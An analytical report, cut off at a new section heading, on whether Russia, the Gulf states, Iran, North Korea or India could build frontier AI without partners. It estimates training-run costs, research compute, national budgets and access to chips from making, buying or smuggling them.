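# Could Russia, the Gulf States, Iran, North Korea or a Nonaligned Middle Power Build Frontier AI Alone?

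## What would a state have to assemble to build frontier AI alone?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the developers who build them. In 2026 almost all of those developers are American or Chinese. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated computation behind the models in a large public database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Many other governments want AI that they control, and a few, including Russia and Iran, cannot count on buying AI from American firms.

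Whether any of these states could build a frontier model without partners is partly a question of industrial policy, but it also matters for international agreements. Several groups have proposed that the leading countries develop advanced AI together or agree to slow it down, and such a deal is worth much less if a state outside it can catch up.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model does useful things. Long before the training run that produces the released model, researchers train many smaller models to test ideas about design, data and training procedure, and they drop most of those ideas. This takes skilled people and a lot of chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given level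 of capability with less computation, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. This is one informed guess, but if it is roughly right, a state that saved up for a single big training run would have paid for the smaller source of progress.

The final training run comes next, in which thousands of linked chips process vast amounts of text and code for weeks or months. Developers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. At half that speed, 12,000 H100s would complete 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

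Other chips are faster or slower than the H100, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, does this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on specifications on paper, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. It is still the best common unit for compute, the computing capacity available to a developer or country.

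After the final run, developers train the model further on expert demonstrations, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of an international scientific assessment. The data for it is also the hardest to get. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the raw text for frontier training is public, but experts have to write and label the later material, and companies keep theirs private. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its composite index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. This acceleration roughly coincided with a new emphasis on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.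 A newcomer that used only the older method of adding more text and chips would miss much of this improvement.

Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips. Training takes a fixed amount of computing power, but the amount needed for inference grows with use and with the difficulty of the work. The British government's AI Security Institute examined 289 software and hacking tasks for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that the longer a task takes a person, the more text a model has to generate to solve it. A state with a first-rate model but few chips could run only a few copies on long research projects or cyber operations.

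All four kinds of work rely on the same physical infrastructure. One AI chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts. A state would also have to keep buying new chips, because the median leading chip stayed in use for frontier training for 3.9 years after its release. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, which helps explain why cheap energy gives a country only a limited advantage. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper covering 85 countries, calculates that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12% to 20% between countries, because hardware accounts for most of the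 cost and everyone pays the world price for it.

A useful test of whether a state can build frontier AI alone is whether it could keep going after foreign suppliers and partners refused to help. No country now builds it entirely on its own. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, more than any country can easily cover. Even American developers depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for nearly all their leading chips, and TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for its most complex machines.

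### Joint projects and the states outside them

In a joint project, several states develop frontier AI together or agree on common limits to its development. Published designs differ a good deal over who belongs.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposed project on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chip-making such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. China could apply to join later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours an American-led project with allies, and argues that collaboration with China is neither feasible nor desirable.

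Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a partnership in which mid-sized economies would pool chips, researchers and data to build their own frontier models without the United States or China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

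Scher and colleagues worry that an outsider will finish building the AI that others have paused. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". Who that actor is matters a great deal, but they don't specify it. Forethought worries instead that a non-member could steal the project's model weights and build on them carelessly.

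In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that the NATO states and China have signed a cap on training compute, and that a state well behind them then acquires enough chips to train at the cap. Signatories would want to leave in time to stay ahead, so Finke recommends a withdrawal notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might also count as the kind of fundamental change of circumstances that lets a party leave a treaty under international law. If so, an outsider could break up an agreement by looking as if it might train a frontier model, even if it never did.

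### Positions and goals

What a state needs depends on whether it is under sanctions, free to trade or defecting from a joint project. An outsider under sanctions, as Russia, Iran and North Korea are now, has to smuggle advanced chips, make its own or find a supplier willing to ignore the rules. An outsider free to trade can buy chips under licence, rent compute abroad and hire foreign engineers. A defector, meaning a member that leaves the project or secretly breaks its rules, starts well ahead of both because it already has installed chips, staff who know the current methods and possibly a copy of the weights. Forethought wants kill switches in the project's data centres and encrypted weights split among the founders to guard against defection, chiefly by the United States.

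A state that relies on imports may lose access to them if it tries to build frontier AI. In Forethought's design, a non-member stays "in good standing", with access to AI-related trade, only if it agrees to stop training frontier models. A state that tried to buy its way to the frontier would therefore lose its suppliers. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder bargain already in place, in which the United Arab Emirates gets access to American frontier compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. The prospects of a state that relies on imports depend on how far it could get with the chips it held when the supply stopped.

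What a state needs also depends on its goal. To match the frontier, it would have to keep adding compute. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so a state that made one huge purchase and then stopped would soon hold a much smaller share of the world's compute.

A state would need less compute to follow the leaders at a fixed lag than to match them. Suppose that the leaders' largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor a each year. A follower that reaches each capability L years late then needs only 1/(g × a)^L of the compute that the leaders are using by that time. If both factors were 3, a round number chosen for illustration, a one-year lag would cut the requirement to a ninth, or to a third if the leaders kept their new methods secret.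 The follower's compute would still have to triple each year, because the leaders' compute would be tripling.

A state can currently do some of this following at almost no cost, because several developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Any state with enough chips for inference can stay about that far behind for as long as the releases continue. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues expect security agencies to push for an end to the releases once open models become dangerous enough.

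A state might instead want one dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in foreign computer networks. Unlike the frontier, this target is largely fixed. If better methods cut the computing needed by the same illustrative factor of 3 each year, a training run 27 times too large for a country's chips would become feasible after three years without any new chips, provided that those methods reach the country. Cyber capabilities are a partial exception, because defenders will be using newer AI to fix the flaws. Even so, a state with no hope of matching the frontier could develop a capability that a joint project was set up to prevent.

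### Who has the compute now

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which drew on customs records in October 2026. Many policy papers still use an older split of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, which comes from a much less complete count. The version in Abecassis, Barry and colleagues lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, about 1.4 million in all. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at over 15 million.

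The customs-based figures leave about 18% for all other countries, and Epoch AI's headline numbers do not divide this share among the Gulf, India, Russia and the rest. Announced construction roughly indicates who is trying. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists gigawatt-scale plans totaling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India, and none in Russia, Iran or North Korea. Many of these sites may open late or never. The same forecast projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% of compute by the end of the decade.

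Counting compute by location also overstates how much of it governments control. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and some of their data centres are abroad. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks more than 170 national projects meant to give countries their own AI. Over three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases the partner is American.

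Even one per cent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, more than ten times what the 10^26 FLOP run described above would occupy. Several states could therefore each manage one large training run if they gathered their chips in one place. It is much harder to pay for the experiments, later training and inference as well, and then to do it all again with better hardware.

Most of the candidates are called middle powers. Scholars of international relations dispute the term, and writers on AI often use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others deploy AI. It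 sets the frontier at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but below that threshold. A nonaligned middle power has no binding alliance with the United States or China, and India is the largest.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues doubt that any single middle power could sustain a frontier programme on domestic compute without a wartime economy, which would do more political damage than any government could withstand. They had democracies in mind. Political damage is less of a restraint on Russia, which turned much of its economy over to war production after 2022, and on North Korea, whose leaders do not face elections. But sanctions restrict what both countries can buy, as they do for Iran. The Gulf states have capital and energy but rely on American chips that come with conditions. India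 can trade with almost everyone, but it is much poorer and has to weigh a frontier programme against other demands on its budget.

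## What does a frontier programme cost, and which states could pay?

The compute for one final training run costs a few hundred million dollars, and even North Korea could probably raise that much. Frontier companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Running experiments and serving paying customers account for most of the difference, so a state's bill depends largely on how many experiments it can avoid and how many people it wants to serve.

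### The price of one training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a run with a simple formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour.

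A training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, would cost about $160 million on H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. An H100 has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format Denain and Wu assume unless a developer reports another. At 35% utilisation, it completes about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take about 80 million chip-hours, or 100 days on some 33,000 chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate, and a developer that also reached 50% utilisation could finish in the same time with only 12,000 chips and $56 million. Only one model in Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit training.

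The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so their estimates for the same run range from $120 million to $560 million. These ranges are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A newcomer running its first large cluster would probably start near the expensive end.

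Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less fully. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a quarter of the 10^26 operations went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, that quarter would take 70 million chip-hours, more than the other three quarters combined, and the whole run would cost about $260 million.

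Many current frontier models are smaller than this example. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's American developer, Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that some of these smaller models set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

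Some models may be larger. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, the leading model of mid-2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a successor planned for early 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. At the prices above, those runs would cost $480 million and $2.4 billion. Nesov also guesses that newer methods have since cut the compute needed for a model as good as Fable 5.0 to about a third. If so, the final training run for such a model would now cost $160 million for a buyer who knew those methods.

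A newcomer would not know all of them. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company believes it trains more efficiently than other developers. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it also argues that California's threshold is now too high and recommends lowering it to 10^25 FLOPs, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. By the same formula, a run of that size costs about $16 million.

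### How much the experiments add

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models it did not release.

Denain and Wu checked whether other companies divide their spending in the same way. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs with the formula above. They matched each spending period to the models released a quarter later, since developers pay for a model's compute months before release, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute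 spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

These shares imply that research compute for the $160 million run would cost about $0.7 billion at MiniMax's ratio, $1.3 billion at Z.ai's and $1.7 billion at OpenAI's.

Three companies are a small sample, and each share is uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. Z.ai's disclosure covers the computing it bought from outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%. Each share also compares about a year of research spending with all the models a company released, so applying it here treats one run as a programme's whole output for the year. But final runs were a small part of spending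 at all three companies, and a finance ministry that budgeted only for the final run would probably need four to ten times as much.

Salaries add to the compute bill. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the full development cost of a few older models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including company shares, and energy for 2% to 6%. If that split still held, a research compute bill of $0.7 to $1.7 billion would mean a total of roughly $1 to $3.3 billion. That would buy one model at California's threshold, with enough experiments to have a reasonable chance of getting it right. All the states considered here except Iran and North Korea could pay that without much difficulty.

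### What the leaders spend in a year

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

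So a company that trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP still spends, every year, about 250 times the price of the example run. Much of this pays for inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around one billion users. If the same split holds in 2026, OpenAI is spending about $25 billion on research and training, around fifteen times the $1.7 billion that its 2024 ratio implies for a one-model programme.

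The extra money mainly buys speed and more attempts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. If one job could spread across all of OpenAI's chips, the example run would take about two days instead of 100. A serious mistake in a final run could set a state with 33,000 chips back by months, while OpenAI could repeat the run within a week.

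Commercial developers also recover much of their spending, which a state programme without customers could not do. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), also citing the Financial Times, puts operating losses for one quarter at $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic, so Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly everything it does. Investors cover OpenAI's shortfall, which *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) puts at $45 billion in cash for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027. A government that matched either company's research would save on inference, but taxpayers or a sovereign fund would have to cover the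 entire cost.

These sums are also rising fast. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute over the coming years would cost about $600 billion, and that the figure had risen to $856 billion by July. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that would cost far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they can raise themselves, but concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to stop them soon.

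A state that cannot rent from an American cloud company would have to buy its own data centre. The standard large data centre now draws a gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its cost at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts, so one gigawatt would power about 0.9 million H100-equivalents with similar chips, and more with newer ones.

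Epoch AI's $38 billion figure is a modelled cost for a typical American site. It assumes a gigawatt of power for the computing equipment alone, Nvidia GB200 servers, an experienced American owner and electricity from the grid. Spread over the life of the equipment, all costs come to about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, so quoted prices can differ a lot depending on which measure they use. A state that had to build its own power plant or buy smuggled chips would pay more than any of these estimates.

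### State budgets

The table below compares the cost of the example run, a gigawatt site and a year of OpenAI's compute with what six governments spend. The military spending figures are 2024 estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The other public-finance figures are rounded, mostly date from 2023 to 2025, and use market exchange rates.

| State | Government spending per year | Military spending | Sovereign funds | One run ($0.16bn) as share of government spending | Gigawatt site ($38bn) | A leader's year of compute ($50bn) |
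|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about $500bn (federal) | $149bn | about $170bn, of which about $50bn is liquid | 0.03% | 8% | 10% |
| United Arab Emirates | about $110bn (all emirates) | no recent estimate | about $2,000bn | 0.15% | 35% | 45% |
| Saudi Arabia | about $350bn | $80bn | about $900bn | 0.05% | 11% | 14% |
| Iran | very roughly $50bn | $8bn | largely lent to the government | 0.3% | 75% | 100% |
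| North Korea | unknown; whole economy about $30bn | unknown | none known | 0.5% of the economy | 130% of the economy | 170% of the economy |
| India | about $590bn (central) | $86bn | none of comparable size | 0.03% | 6% | 8% |

Market exchange rates are roughly the right way to compare states' budgets for a frontier programme, because chips sell at world prices. They do make poor countries look poorer than they are, since a dollar buys more engineering time in Bangalore or Novosibirsk than in San Francisco. Iran's budget is the hardest to convert, because the official and market values of the rial are far apart.

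Every state in the table could afford one run. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single theft in February 2025. That is more than nine times the price of the run and close to the upper estimate for a research programme around it. That programme would cost Iran about a fifth of its official military budget. Both governments have paid for nuclear and missile programmes under sanctions, so this cost alone would not deter them.

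A gigawatt site would cost about $38 billion, which is more than North Korea's annual output and would take up most of the Iranian government's annual spending. Russia could pay for one, but the price equals a quarter of its 2024 military spending and most of the liquid part of its National Wealth Fund, which it has been using to cover wartime deficits. Western governments have also kept about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves frozen since 2022, so dollars and euros for imports are scarcer than the size of the federal budget suggests. India's government spends slightly more than Russia's, but for about ten times as many people. A year of compute on the scale of a leading AI developer's would cost more than half of what India spends on its armed forces.

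The Gulf states, by contrast, have modest annual budgets and enormous savings. The Emirati funds could in principle cover a leading AI developer's 2026 costs every year for decades. They could not sell everything at once without losing money, and their owners want income after the oil runs out, but even a small share of their holdings would pay for much of a programme. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is less than half their size, and much of its money is invested in domestic companies and building projects.

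These percentages will soon be out of date. If a leading developer's compute bill triples again, from $50 billion in 2026 to $150 billion in 2027, it will exceed the combined annual spending of the Emirati governments and match what Russia spent on its military in the third year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. According to Epoch AI, worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, far more than the total annual spending of any government in the table.

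### Leicht's $500 billion project

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has published the most detailed public estimate of what a state-backed frontier developer would cost. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. The group would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later.

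More than half of the money goes on chips and data centres. Leicht assumes about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts, for $275 to $300 billion. Another $25 billion goes on renting compute until the sites are ready, and $13 billion on energy and the grid. Staff cost $65 billion, including compensation for the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving American companies. Buying existing developers such as Mistral costs $25 billion, and access to foreign AI coding agents $3 billion. The final $80 billion, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", funds cheaper electricity and direct payments to keep the support of voters and host regions.

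These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, which is consistent with the total, but some of the individual estimates are rough. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $190 to $230 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be inexperienced and would be buying in a crowded market. The allowance for 150 senior researchers is $10 billion, although at the stated pay of $5 to $8 million a year they would earn at most $4.8 billion in four years. Leicht says the numbers are guesses and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. They are in line with what the leaders spend. The programme's $125 billion a year is two and a half times OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026, and OpenAI's spending is still rising.

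Leicht argues that no country could fund this alone, because capital markets outside the United States and China are too shallow and treasuries would have to cover most of the cost. That holds for the democracies Leicht has in mind and, going by the table, for Russia and India too. Spending $125 billion a year would take a quarter of Russia's federal budget and about a fifth of India's. The Emirates are the exception, at least in principle, because $500 billion is about a quarter of their sovereign funds. An authoritarian government could also leave out most of the $80 billion for voters, and a state with its own AI companies could skip some of the acquisitions. These savings would bring the total down to about $400 billion, which Iran and North Korea still could not afford.

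In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the project's cost. Leicht also said that the G7 countries without the United States could afford the original sum, but that probably no treasury would happily pay its share of a speculative venture with no business case.

### Following for less

Critics of such large estimates point to developers that have come close to the leaders on much smaller budgets. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral matched leading models while spending less. It puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years.

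Leicht answers that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models are misleading, because they cover only the final run and leave out the experiments and the AI agents that help with research. This is a fair objection to the usual figure of a few million dollars, but it doesn't apply to the Hong Kong disclosures, which include the experiments. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million over a slightly later 12-month period. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of them in 2024. The Chinese companies had less to find out for themselves, since much of what works at the frontier reaches other developers within months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, came out more than a year after the period these accounts cover and may well have cost much more.

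Leicht also objects that a follower isn't worth having. If the United States keeps selling access to its best models, a country is better off buying them. If it stops, followers can no longer study frontier models or train on their outputs, and they fall further behind as the leaders' own coding agents speed up the leaders' research. This argument is strong for Germany or Canada but weaker for Russia, Iran and North Korea. Those three cannot count on buying American AI in either case, and a model a year behind may be the best one they can control. A joint project would also have to take such a model into account, even if nobody would pay to use it.

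OpenAI's past budgets give a rough upper estimate of the cost of staying some way behind the frontier. Its research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and about $8 billion in 2025, if half of the 2025 budget went to research. Repeating the 2025 effort in 2026, experiments included, would cost about 1.6% of government spending in Russia, 1.4% in India, 2% in Saudi Arabia, 7% in the Emirates and 16% in Iran. In North Korea it would cost more than a quarter of the whole economy. Learning from published work would lower the cost, perhaps by a lot. But to stay a year behind, a state would have to increase its spending as fast as OpenAI had the year before. If spending tripled each year, it would reach $72 billion by 2028, or about 14% of Russia's current federal spending.

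## Can a state buy, make or smuggle enough chips?

A state that can pay for a frontier programme still has to get AI chips. It could make them itself, buy them from China, buy or rent American ones, or smuggle them.

A state needs fewer chips than the leaders' stocks suggest. The example run of 10^26 FLOP takes 80 million H100-hours, and experiments bring the total to four to ten times that. A stock of roughly 40,000 to 95,000 H100-equivalents could therefore produce one such model a year, with little capacity left for inference.

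A stock of that size would have been impressive quite recently. Epoch AI lists a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents as the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024. The record has since doubled every seven months, and by late 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000.

### Making the chips

Making an AI chip takes four main steps, and only a few companies can do each of them. The first is lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. A manufacturer with older machines can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive.

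Export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China. As a result, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits at most 113 million transistors into a square millimetre in mass production, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for ASML's best machines until after 2030.

TSMC then turns the wafers into working processors, called dies. This is harder for AI chips than for phone chips because AI dies are much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is about e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory that gets 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone processor, would get 12% at 800 square millimetres, the size of a large AI die.

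The next step is packaging, in which TSMC mounts processors and memory side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. One faulty part can ruin the whole package, even if all the other parts work.

Nvidia buys its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM is made of stacked memory dies and delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. A newcomer would have to outbid Nvidia for HBM, which is so scarce that even Nvidia is reducing the amount in its next flagship chip.

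China has struggled to copy this chain. When analysts took apart Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American export controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

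None of the states assessed here has a chip factory nearly as advanced as SMIC's. Abu Dhabi comes closest through ownership, because its sovereign fund Mubadala has long controlled the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. But in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips, the class SMIC now makes, and its factories are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. If China can't replace ASML's machines this decade, Russia and India are very unlikely to.

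A state could also design its own chip and pay TSMC to make it, as Google and Amazon do. American rules have made this harder too, by presuming that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives manufacturers fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence.

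### Buying from China

Huawei is the most plausible supplier for a state that cannot get American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

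Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which have slower memory and which Huawei designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input. They account for about 375,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, leaving about half a million better suited to training.

Huawei also still relies on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips use Chinese HBM. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. This would still be far less than Nvidia's output, but it might leave much more for export.

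Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of what a customer could get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, one-eighteenth that of Colossus 2, and its cost at $6.4 billion. Builders cleared the land in October 2023, the first AI building opened in June 2025, and the site reached its present capacity in August 2026, by which time it had matched the world record of two years earlier. Each H100-equivalent cost about $79,000, compared with roughly $42,000 at the typical American price of $38 billion per gigawatt, or less with newer Nvidia chips.

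A site like Horinger would be big enough on paper for the one-model programme described above, but the software is a serious problem. Nvidia's programming tools are much more mature than Huawei's, so developers get more of the theoretical speed out of Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips and could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built on their own, and whose hardware was public, were trained on Chinese chips. A Russian or Iranian team would have less experience than DeepSeek and probably less help from Huawei.

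China would also have to be willing to sell. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, expects China's chip shortage to worsen as its developers' demand grows. Supplying 40,000 to 95,000 H100-equivalents would take 8% to 19% of Huawei's output of chips suited to training. Beijing could do that for one friendly government, but Chinese developers would go without those chips.

China is also preparing rules that would give it more say over such deals. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source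 releases, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But a state that bought a Huawei cluster would probably need Chinese engineers and know-how to make it work, and Beijing could refuse to license some of that help if the draft becomes law. A state that switched from American to Chinese technology would still depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

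### Buying or renting American chips

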